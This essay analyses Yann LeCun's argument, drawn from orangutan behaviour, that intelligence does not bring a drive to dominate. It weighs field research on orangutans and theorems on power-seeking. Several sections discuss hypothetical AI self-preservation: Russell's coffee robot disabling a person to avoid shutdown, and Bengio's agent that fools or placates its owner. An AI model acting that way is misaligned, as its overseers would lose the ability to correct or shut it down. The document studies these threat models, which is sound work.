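# LeCun's orangutan argument that intelligence does not imply a drive to dominate

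## What LeCun claims and how the argument is built

The orangutan argument is Yann LeCun's reply to the fear that machines more intelligent than people would try to take control. LeCun says orangutans are almost as intelligent as humans but have no wish to dominate anyone. He concludes that this wish comes from the evolution of animals that live in ranked groups, not from intelligence. Machines have no such ancestry, so he thinks they will want to dominate only if someone builds that desire into them.

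LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method of training neural networks behind most current AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta. He now chairs AMI Labs and is a professor at New York University, according to *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and James Manyika.

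### Four terms

The dispute is about what an agent wants and why. An agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, an ape or a machine. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as when someone plays the piano at home because she enjoys it. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a commuter wants a bus ticket only because she needs it to get to work.

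A *dominance drive* is a motive to rank above or control others for its own sake. A dinner guest who must win every argument, even the ones nobody else cares about, has something like it. A parent who takes scissors away from a toddler also exerts control, but does so to keep the toddler from getting hurt. Both are *power-seeking* in a small way, since that term covers any attempt to gain or keep control over resources, options or other agents, whatever the motive.

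*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a person who wants to write a novel and a person who wants to open a bakery both start by saving money, and both look before they cross the road.

### LeCun's statements from 2019 to 2026

The argument goes back at least to 26 September 2019, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. The article disputes the picture of AI given by HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. LeCun and Zador argue that such stories seem plausible because people conflate intelligence with the urge to dominate. They trace this confusion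 to human descent from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped an individual to rise in rank and reproduce. In their view, intelligence is one useful adaptation among others and no more generates that urge "than horns do". It is a means of achieving goals, which natural selection gave humans as instincts, and AI systems never went through natural selection.

In a thought experiment in their article, LeCun and Zador suggested that humans who had evolved from orangutans or elephants might see no tight link between intelligence and dominance, and might think of intelligence as an aid to cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, "although competing males occasionally fight for access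 to females". LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected on Facebook that a machine could seek power without any urge to dominate.

LeCun later dropped both the remark about fighting males and the hormone. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian debating series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against the motion, with Max Tegmark and Bengio for it. In an interview recorded ahead of the event on 22 June, which The Hub published, LeCun attributed dominance and submission among humans to our being "a social species with a hierarchical organization". He said baboons and chimpanzees are organized the same way, but orangutans are not and "don't have any desire to dominate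 anybody". He then said that people would build machines to be subservient. This was a side point in the interview, and his main message was that AI safety is an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable.

LeCun's change of explanation from testosterone to social life matters because the elephant example from 2019 fits poorly with the newer explanation. If group living produced the drive to dominate, female elephants should have it more than males do, but LeCun and Zador reported the reverse. LeCun can answer that he means *hierarchical* group living, as he said in 2023. That answer is reasonable, but it brings his explanation close to saying that animals with dominance hierarchies have a drive for dominance.

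LeCun also wrote in a 2023 Twitter post that humans will remain the "apex species" after AI has overtaken them in intelligence. By this he meant the species that sets the overall agenda, which need not be the smartest. He named chimpanzees, baboons and wolves as animals with a drive to dominate, and said orangutans are "pretty darn smart" but lack that drive because they are not social. The post also compares AI to a brilliant staff member who doesn't want the boss's job, a comparison he has kept using. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported that he also said nobody is designing AI to compete with humans for the same resources, or with survival and reproduction as its main goal. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he described AI systems as diligent research assistants, perhaps better at science than the scientists, and said "we will still be their boss".

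Some of LeCun's posts from his years at Meta went further. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quoted him as writing that evolution hardwired humans with drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He uses "hardwired" for drives fixed by evolution in animals or by designers in machines. Readers complained that people had used such claims to defend slavery and colonialism. LeCun replied that he doesn't believe in a natural hierarchy, and that the existence of hierarchies in human societies doesn't make any particular one preordained. Harrison Dupré thought he was contradicting himself, but he wasn't, or at least not obviously, because a species can have drives to compete for rank without anybody's rank being settled in advance.

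The fullest version of the argument is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. LeCun began with an opposing argument that he called preposterous. It holds that because the more intelligent species in nature seem to end up dominating the others and sometimes wiping them out, AI systems more intelligent than humans would eliminate humans too, "if not by design, simply because they don't care about us". LeCun said that AI systems will not be a species competing with humans and will not desire to dominate, because that desire has to be hardwired. He said evolution hardwired it in humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves. Non-social species like orangutans do not have it, he said, "and they are as smart as we are, almost".

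The orangutan argument is a good short statement of the case, but it also shows a gap. The fear LeCun described covers both machines that eliminate people on purpose and machines that do so because they don't care. The orangutan example is evidence only about the wish to dominate, which a machine that pushed people aside out of indifference would not need.

LeCun made the point again in February 2026 at the Synapse India Conclave in Gurugram, where the journalist Shoma Chaudhury asked him about the chances of "world domination" by some future superintelligence. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he answered that people expect superintelligence to dominate because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know, but that the human desire for domination comes from being social animals who crave prestige.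 Machines would have that desire only if people hardwired it into them, he said, and "of course, we won't do that". The reported answer does not cite orangutans or any other animal as evidence for where the desire comes from, so the older versions of the argument are the ones worth testing.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. Orangutans are highly intelligent.
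2. Orangutans have no dominance drive.
3. So intelligence does not produce the dominance drive; the evolution of social species does.
4. A machine has only the drives that its designers give it.
5. Designers will not give it a dominance drive.
6. So intelligent machines will not try to dominate.

LeCun's inference from orangutans to the claim that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate is sound. If orangutans are intelligent and lack that drive, as he says, they refute the view that every sufficiently intelligent creature wants to dominate. Whether he describes them correctly is a question for field research.

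A harder question is how intelligent orangutans must be for the argument to work. A few minutes before calling them almost as smart as humans, LeCun told Fridman that intelligence has many dimensions and that nobody can rank two different kinds of creature on it. He said orangutans beat humans at many of the skills needed to survive in a forest. If he is right that such rankings are impossible, "almost as smart" has no clear meaning. His argument doesn't need the phrase, because any plainly intelligent animal without a drive to dominate would refute the claim that intelligence implies one. But an opponent can then restrict that claim to the abilities that make humans formidable, such as planning years ahead or organising thousands of strangers. Orangutans offer little evidence about whether a creature could have those abilities without a drive to dominate.

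One counterexample is not enough to support the other half of premise 3, that social evolution produces the drive. LeCun supports it by comparing two great apes. He says chimpanzees, which are social, have the drive and orangutans, which are solitary, lack it. Wolves and baboons also have it, and nobody attributes that to exceptional intelligence. The pattern is suggestive, but it consists of a handful of species that LeCun picked as illustrations, and one of his examples, elephants, fits only with the repair described above.

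LeCun also argues that among humans, the smartest are rarely the ones who want to rule. He made this point in the 2019 article, and in the interview with The Hub he added that international politics offers plenty of examples. In October 2023, as Business Insider reported, he told the *Financial Times* that the link between intelligence and a desire to dominate is "not even true for humans", and mentioned Albert Einstein and other scientists. He has also pointed out that political and military leaders often have advisers cleverer than themselves. These observations have no measurements behind them, and who ends up in office is poor evidence of who wanted to be there. Still, most people have met someone very clever with no wish to be in charge, so LeCun could rely on such examples if the field evidence on orangutans went against him, and his argument would be only slightly weaker.

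Premise 4 moves from animals to machines. LeCun bases it on two claims, that AI did not evolve and that people build such systems deliberately and so decide what goes into them. The second does not follow from the first, because a machine with no evolutionary past might still pick up, in training, some tendency that its designers never chose. LeCun concedes this point about today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He told Fridman that they are not controllable, and he told The Hub that they are "intrinsically unsafe". He does not regard them as a counterexample because he is talking about a different kind of AI that he hopes will replace them, one that optimises an explicit objective with safety constraints inside it. Premise 4 is therefore partly a forecast that this kind of AI will replace language models.

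Premise 5 is a forecast about people. LeCun argues that customers will not want dangerous machines, so only people with bad intentions have a reason to build them, and he expects the better-funded majority to have more powerful AI than those people do. The orangutan example does not support this premise. LeCun told Fridman that the desire to *submit*, like the desire to dominate, belongs to social species, so an orangutan has no more wish to obey than to command. The example illustrates only the absence of a drive to dominate, and engineers would have to supply all of the obedience LeCun promises.

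### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People who debate LeCun's orangutan argument are often arguing about different conclusions. The modest one is that intelligence alone does not entail a drive to dominate, and the strong one is that advanced AI will not seek power unless somebody sets out to make it do so. LeCun moves between them quickly, sometimes within a sentence or two.

The modest conclusion that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate also follows from a thesis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, even though he is one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI. His orthogonality thesis, proposed in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligent system could have the final goal of curing diseases or of counting grains of sand. LeCun and Zador's statement that intelligence provides the means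 and never the goal is close to the same idea.

But the thesis is only about what is possible. It allows for a brilliant assistant with no ambitions, but also for a brilliant machine that wants to dominate, or that wants something that happens to be bad for people. How likely each of these is depends on how people build and train the machines, so LeCun also needs premises 4 and 5. The blogger Belshaw accepts only part of the argument. In *AI, domination, and moral character*, he found it reasonable that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, but "laughable" that developers could give AI systems a moral character, given how easily users had got round the safeguards on existing ones.

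The strong conclusion does not quite follow even if every premise is true. Premises 4 and 5 imply that the machine has no drive to dominate, but the strong conclusion is about what the machine will do, and the parent with the scissors takes control without any such drive. LeCun also needs the premise that a machine would seek power only if it wanted power for its own sake. Bostrom rejects that premise. He presented instrumental convergence alongside the orthogonality thesis in the same 2012 paper, and he holds both.

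## Whether orangutans are intelligent and free of a drive to dominate

LeCun is right that orangutans are intelligent. His claim that they have no drive to dominate is roughly right about females but largely wrong about adult males, who compete to dominate one another and sometimes cause serious injuries when they fight.

### How intelligent orangutans are

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten were about objects, such as keeping track of a treat while the experimenter moved the cup that hid it, or using a stick to pull in a reward. The other six were about other minds, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

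On the object tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were right in about 68% of trials and the orangutans in about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right in about 74% and the two ape species in 33 to 36%. The orangutans judged quantities as well as the others but did worse on problems about space and cause and effect. They were younger than the chimpanzees, six years old on average against ten, but the gap between the two species remained after Herrmann and colleagues corrected for age.

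LeCun's claim that orangutans are "almost as smart as we are" is about right only if it compares them with toddlers on problems about objects. He presumably meant adults, and no orangutan comes near an adult human in language, mathematics or science.

Orangutans do better in comparisons with other primates. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled published experiments on nine kinds of problem, including detours, tool use and memory for hidden food, to test whether a single score for each genus could account for the results. The scores correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between genera, and orangutans and the genus that contains chimpanzees and bonobos had the best scores. The data included no humans and no social problems, and some samples were tiny. In one memory test, orangutans came first at every delay,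 but the test included only one orangutan.

LeCun told Fridman that nobody can rank different creatures by intelligence, and research on primates partly supports him. Deaner and colleagues also reject a single scale of intelligence, though they think some primates have a general advantage across many kinds of problem. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, reports that differences between species explained 17% of the variation in performance, and that another 17% came from species being good at some kinds of task and poor at others. A rough ranking of primates is therefore possible but leaves out a lot.

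Orangutans are intelligent by LeCun's own standard. Earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he listed four abilities as essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. Social skill is not on the list, so the apes' low scores on social tasks do not count against their intelligence by that standard. Those scores matter more to an opponent who says that only humanlike intelligence brings a desire for control. Orangutans were furthest behind the children in learning from others and reading their intentions, which are useful abilities for organising or manipulating people.

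The tests may not distinguish species well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave Herrmann's tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tasks were built around human skills and may hide real differences between other primates. But if the scores are even roughly right, they support LeCun's argument. He says baboons have a drive to dominate and orangutans lack it, and intelligence would be an unlikely explanation for that difference if the two species score about the same.

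### What males do to each other

Adult male orangutans come in two forms. Flanged males have large cheek pads, called flanges, and a throat pouch that lets them make very loud "long calls". Unflanged males lack these features but can father young. A male may stay unflanged for ten years or much longer before he becomes flanged, and the change is permanent.

van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males*, followed orangutans for 15 years at Tuanan, a forest site on Borneo. Observers there can hear long calls from at least 1,300 metres away. The calls tell other orangutans where the male is, which may attract females and keep rivals at a distance. Males who are dominant in an area generally call more and more often answer the calls of others. Flanged males could consistently drive off unflanged ones. Among the flanged males themselves, dominance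 shifted even within short periods.

In those 15 years the observers saw only 132 hostile encounters in which they could identify both males, or about nine a year. This fits the 2019 Scientific American article, which called such fights occasional. But the low number is weak evidence about what males want, because they range alone over large areas and can use the calls to avoid each other, so they seldom meet. How they behave when they do meet is more informative.

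Dunkel, Arora and colleagues (2013) report in *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* that flanged males on Sumatra never associate with each other and are hostile when they meet. Flanged males on Borneo fight more often. Dunkel and colleagues also describe an unflanged male at Ketambe, on Sumatra, who grew flanges after an intruder displaced the dominant male, and then challenged the intruder.

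Some males may wait so long to grow flanges because of competition for mates. On Sumatra, the dominant flanged male can keep most matings with fertile females to himself, so a lower-ranking flanged male may father almost no young. An unflanged male can still find some mates by travelling widely, and may do best to stay unflanged until he has a chance of becoming dominant. Dunkel and colleagues saw one male grow flanges in 58 male-years of observation at a Sumatran site, against four in 35 male-years at Tuanan, on Borneo. The samples are small and the explanation is not settled. If it is right, male orangutans have evolved to time their physical development around the competition for dominance, which would count against the claim that they have no drive to dominate.

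Males also use force against females. Kralick (2026), in *No More Sneaking Around*, reviews five decades of research on forced mating. Early field workers thought it was the strategy of unflanged males, while flanged males courted and fought. Later studies found that both kinds of male mate with and without force. In a 1985 study, small males forced 144 of their 151 matings, and large males forced 13 of 28. Forced mating is certainly control over another animal, but its aim is mating, so by itself it is evidence of power-seeking and not of a dominance drive.

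Kralick also found 21 cases after 2002 in which authors repeated the outdated account of unflanged males, often to support claims that human males are naturally aggressive. Both this use of the orangutan and LeCun's use of it as an example of a creature with no wish to dominate anybody depend on a simplified picture of the animal.

LeCun could reply that male orangutans fight because they want mates and don't care about rank. This is a fair distinction, and field observations can't easily settle whether it holds, because researchers record what an animal does and have to guess at its motive. But the same reply would apply to his other examples. High rank also helps male chimpanzees and baboons mate, and LeCun and Zador wrote that dominance helped our primate ancestors reproduce. If fighting over mates doesn't count as a drive to dominate in orangutans, it is hard to see why it should in chimpanzees.

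### Females, food and living alone

Females come much closer to LeCun's description. *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans* (White, Snaith and colleagues, 2008) draws on nine years of data and more than 22,300 hours of observation, and reports that females have few competitive interactions, though they sometimes compete directly for food. *Characterizing Social Interactions and Grouping Patterns of Sumatran Orangutans* reports that orangutans were intolerant of each other mainly when feeding together in large fig trees, and more tolerant when travelling together.

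In the most violent known case among females, a young female and an unflanged male on Borneo killed an older female. The attack lasted 33 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Orangutan Attack*. The young female started it, and the male, her companion that week, inflicted the fatal wounds. A flanged male came to the victim's defence. The primatologist Anna Marzec, who witnessed the attack, described the young female's partner as a "hired gun". Researchers had never seen a lethal attack among orangutans before, so this one is weak evidence of how females normally behave. It does show that an orangutan can get help from another against a rival, a skill people usually associate with chimpanzees.

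Orangutans live mostly alone because their food is scattered and often scarce. They like to feed in fairly small fruit trees, which a group would strip quickly and then have to travel further to find the next one. Several orangutans may feed together where there is more food, such as in a large fig tree. In zoos, where they are kept in groups, researchers have described a male controlling fights among the others and bystanders calming quarrels without aggression. Wild females also have different relationships with different neighbours. LeCun's word "non-social" is therefore too strong, since orangutans can live with others but would usually struggle to find enough food as a group in the forest.

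Comparing orangutans on Sumatra and Borneo offers a small test of LeCun's claim that social life produces the drive to dominate. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable, so on his account they should be keener to dominate. The evidence is mixed. Researchers have tended to report long-lasting dominance among males on Sumatra and shifting dominance on Borneo, but the more solitary Bornean males fight more. This suggests that regular contact helps to produce a stable ranking, but that males can be willing to fight for rank without much social life. The comparison is only suggestive, because the islands also differ in other ways, including food.

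Sumatran orangutans also seem to be better problem-solvers than Bornean ones. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested both species in zoos, where living conditions were similar, and the Sumatrans did better. They suggest that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better learners in general. If so, social life can promote intelligence, and some social species will have both high intelligence and a strong interest in rank without either causing the other. That would support LeCun and Zador's view that people connect intelligence with dominance because the two happened to go together in our ancestors.

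### What one species can prove

Male orangutans fight over dominance, so the species as a whole is not the counterexample LeCun needs. But he can make a better argument by comparing the sexes. Herrmann and colleagues tested 17 male and 15 female orangutans and found no difference between them in overall performance on either kind of task. The animals were only three to ten years old, but it is plausible to assume that adult males and females are also about equally intelligent. If they are, intelligence can't explain why males fight over dominance so much more. This comparison is also fairer than one between orangutans and chimpanzees, which differ in diet, group size and much else.

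LeCun and Zador made a similar argument in 2019 that included fighting males and testosterone, both of which LeCun later dropped. Dropping testosterone was reasonable because he and Zador had given no hormone measurements, only a difference between the sexes in two kinds of animal. That difference could have other causes, such as body size or how many mates a male can have.

The pattern is also less general than their examples suggest. The Sumatran Orangutan Society's *The Myth of the Alpha Male* summarises a study of contests between male and female primates in which neither sex had a clear advantage in about 70% of cases. Males tended to dominate where they were much larger than females or had weapons such as long canine teeth. Winning a contest does not prove a desire to dominate, but these results suggest that testosterone is at most part of the explanation. Bonobos also count against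 the hormone theory, since females often outrank males. Leaving out the fighting males was a mistake, because the claim about orangutans is inaccurate without them.

To establish his other claim, that the drive comes from living in social groups, LeCun would need to show that solitary animals generally lack it and that animals in ranked groups generally have it. Solitary territorial animals such as tigers are a difficulty, because they drive rivals out of their territory. LeCun could say that a tiger wants land and mates rather than superiority over other tigers. But he would need the same reply for male orangutans, and he would again have to explain why chimpanzees are different.

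Bonobos fit LeCun's view better, since they live in groups and have ranks. But they are much less violent than chimpanzees, their close relatives, so group life does not determine how fiercely animals compete. The female Asian elephants in the 2019 article are further evidence of this, since they live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Even if LeCun means only groups with hierarchies, he still has to explain why some groups have them and others don't.

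A weaker version of LeCun's premises fits all of this evidence. Intelligent animals can have little interest in dominance, as female orangutans do, and how much interest they have depends largely on what their ancestors gained by competing, whether those ancestors lived in groups or alone. Accepting this does little to weaken his argument about machines. That argument depends on the drive coming from natural selection, and it matters little whether the selection took place in social species, solitary ones or both, because a machine built by engineers has no such ancestry.

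Clever people without ambition and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also support LeCun's modest conclusion, so it does not depend on orangutans. Female orangutans add a real, evolved example of high intelligence with little interest in dominance.

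## Power sought as a means, without any drive to dominate

A machine with no drive to dominate could still try to control people, because control might help it achieve another goal. Critics made this argument to LeCun when he posted his and Zador's 2019 article on Facebook. One commenter, Elliot Olds, described an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown because it could no longer make money, and it would seek more power to increase its earnings. Russell then offered a smaller example that has become the standard one. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the whole exchange.

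### The coffee robot

Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot will press the button, however small the chance of interference, even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct. He called this a simple mathematical observation.

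Suppose, using made-up numbers, that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else matters to it. There is a 0.1 chance that the person will switch it off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If pressing the button removes that risk completely but loses 0.01 of value, perhaps because the coffee cools a little in the meantime, the expected value is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so the robot presses the button.

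More generally, if the chance of a switch-off is *p* and the penalty for pressing the button is *c*, the robot compares 1 − *c* with 1 − *p* and presses only when *c* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's version there is no penalty, so any risk of a switch-off is enough to make the robot press. The calculation includes the harm to the person only if somebody has added it.

Bengio gave a broader version of this argument in his 2023 interview with The Hub. He said self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, and an agent trying to survive and succeed may need to control its environment, including people. It might do this by pleasing or fooling them. For example, a coffee robot could please its owner so much that the owner never thinks of switching it off.

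LeCun's first answer to Russell was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has an interest in self-preservation and you can turn it off. This is right for a robot with a single errand, but many jobs go on indefinitely. Suppose a robot must bring coffee every morning for 1,000 days, and each morning there is a 0.1 chance that the person will switch it off for good. If it leaves the person alone, it can expect to deliver about nine coffees. If it disables the person, it can deliver all 1,000, so it would gain by doing this under any penalty smaller than about 991 coffees. LeCun allowed for such cases in the same list of answers, writing that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

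### Retaliation

Zador doubted that disabling the person would be the robot's best move. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky because others will retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed. In the example, if pressing the button brings a 0.2 chance that someone retaliates by destroying the robot before it delivers the coffee, the robot can expect only 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79. That is less than 0.90, so it leaves the person alone. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch.

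Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem. Pressing the button is the best move in the problem as Russell defined it, and he compared Zador to someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. He also said that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid.

Zador showed that the robot will not always attack, but this doesn't show that only a drive to dominate makes machines dangerous. His robot holds back for the same reason that Russell's attacks, which is to deliver the coffee. Zador also compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely solution. The comparison is only partly fair, because all solutions to the equation are equally correct, whereas the robot ranks its options and takes the best one, however strange it looks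 to us. A real machine might never consider the strange option, though, and in that case Zador's hunch would be right.

Retaliation also protects people only as long as they are able to retaliate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discussing whether humanity will survive advanced AI, argue that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, and that people may be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than they are. In the Facebook exchange, LeCun replied that even a superintelligent machine has physical weaknesses, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than it is. He also said that a machine designed only to stop a rogue machine would win every time, given similar computing resources. Russell called the proposed defences "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that armed defensive robots could have badly chosen goals too. LeCun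 answered that the robots would be like police, with authority only over other AI systems.

### The orangutan rejoinder

LeCun also used orangutans to argue directly against Russell. He wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination in non-social animals such as orangutans. This use of the example is better than the one in his later interviews because it deals with power sought as a means. Orangutans want food, mates and safety, and control over other orangutans could help with all three. If intelligent agents generally sought power because it is useful, orangutans should seek it. LeCun says they don't, so by his argument usefulness must be a weak motive for seeking power, and evolution must have added the strong urge in chimpanzees.

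Hunger also lends this view some support. Evolution gave it to animals rather than leaving them to work out that they must eat to have offspring, which suggests that reasoning about means is often not enough to move an animal. People also pass up many chances to gain power. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, gives the example of a father who needs some power and resources to care for his children. It doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc argues that instrumental convergence doesn't establish how strongly an agent will pursue power or what it will give up to get it.

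LeCun is right in the sense that an instrumental goal is never worth more than the final goals it serves, and is usually worth less. In the coffee example, the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, but removing the threat of the off switch is worth only 0.1. But the robot can both press the button and get the coffee, so it compares the benefit of pressing with the cost of pressing, and even a weak motive is enough if nothing opposes it.

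The evidence from orangutans is also weaker than LeCun suggests, because adult males do fight to dominate each other. If they fight to get mates, they are seeking power as a means. If evolution gave them an urge to beat rivals for its own sake, they have the hardwired drive that LeCun says orangutans lack, despite being mostly solitary. The females fit his description better, but their restraint may have other explanations.

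A female orangutan may gain very little from controlling others. She eats fruit that is scattered through the forest, and a subordinate could not easily collect it and bring it to her. A fight could leave her injured. If she sought power only as a means to other goals, she should therefore leave her neighbours alone. An AI system could have much more to gain from control, because people own the computers it runs on and can cut off its electricity. But if the value of power depends on circumstances, LeCun's critics can't assume that every intelligent machine will seek it.

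Orangutans may also be unable to plan far enough ahead, and they lack the means to control others on a large scale, such as hiring guards or signing contracts. A robot that didn't understand off switches wouldn't disable anybody either, but we couldn't infer from this how it would behave once it did understand them. To test whether agents seek power as a means, we need an animal that can see how control over others would help it later. It is doubtful that orangutans can see this nearly as well as humans can, so LeCun's phrase "almost as smart" matters here, although his simpler argument doesn't need it.

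### What people have done to orangutans

Critics can also point to how humans have treated orangutans. People have cleared the apes' forests for timber, farmland and palm oil. Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Many disappeared from forest that was still standing, which suggests people were killing them as well as destroying their habitat. Ancient humans also nearly wiped out the orangutan, according to the World Economic Forum's *Orangutans have learnt to coexist with humans for 70,000 years*.

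These people wanted wood, money, meat or crops that apes wouldn't raid, and hardly any of them can have wanted to rank above an orangutan. Tegmark told The Hub in 2023 that when humans have driven other species extinct, it has usually been because they wanted something else. In his example, people cut down the rainforest to make money, and the species that lived there died out "more as a by-product".

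Palm oil plantations are a serious problem for the claim that instrumental goals are weak. Nobody wants a plantation for its own sake, yet people have transformed whole landscapes to create them. LeCun could reply that people pursue this goal so strongly because it serves hardwired wants, such as hunger and the desire for status. That is plausible, but a machine could likewise pursue instrumental goals strongly because they serve its objective.

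LeCun answered such comparisons on the Lex Fridman Podcast by saying that AI systems are "not going to be a species that competes with us". He has a point, since evolved species tend to multiply and use whatever food and land they can, and a machine need not want to multiply at all. But loggers and orangutans came into conflict because both had a use for the same forest, not because they were competing for rank or mates. An AI system with a large enough goal could likewise have a use for land and electricity that people need, even if it isn't a species.

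LeCun's answer therefore works only if the goals of AI systems are modest or take people's interests into account. The fate of orangutans shows that an intelligent species can do enormous harm to another without any wish to dominate it. But it doesn't prove that AI systems will lack such goals. It is one case, which critics choose because it went badly, and people have protected many other animals they could have destroyed.

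### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have looked for proofs that don't depend on examples like these. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite LeCun and Zador's article for the view that such fears come from treating machines like people. They then prove several results about Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his robot. In these models, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

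Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent is stuck in one state, so its expected reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has an expected reward of 2/3, so it has more power.

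Their main results come from counting reward functions. Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the hall or switched off. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so the robot does best by staying on in the other four. If there were 99 places to end up instead of two, staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying at once leads to a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

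The proofs cover optimal policies in models with a finite number of states, and real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly removes this limit by extending the results to many other ways of making decisions. A larger limit is that showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't show that they tend to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

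### How much counting goals can tell us

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether counting reward functions tells us much about real agents. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions send the agent there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The example of the robot with 99 places to stand has the same problem, because most orders would favour switching off if we divided "off" into 200 states.

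Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values shows what the agent could easily have been like. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems therefore show that power is useful for most possible goals, but not that training is likely to produce an agent that seizes it.

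An agent may also decline power that would be useful to it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many agents would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad's argument is close to what LeCun meant by weaker drives, and it supports LeCun's view better than the orangutan argument because it doesn't depend on what orangutans do.

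Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks which instrumental goals would still be common if an agent's desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, random desires favour each act equally often. With more options, or with further choices to come, he finds some tendency to leave less to chance, to keep one's present desires and to keep more choices open for later. He finds no such tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, which include gathering resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the case for keeping one's present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

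Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first, and almost certain to if the additional gambles widen its options in every direction. Staying alive usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing.

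But many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is sure to avoid it, because in the second its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose if we know nothing about their goals.

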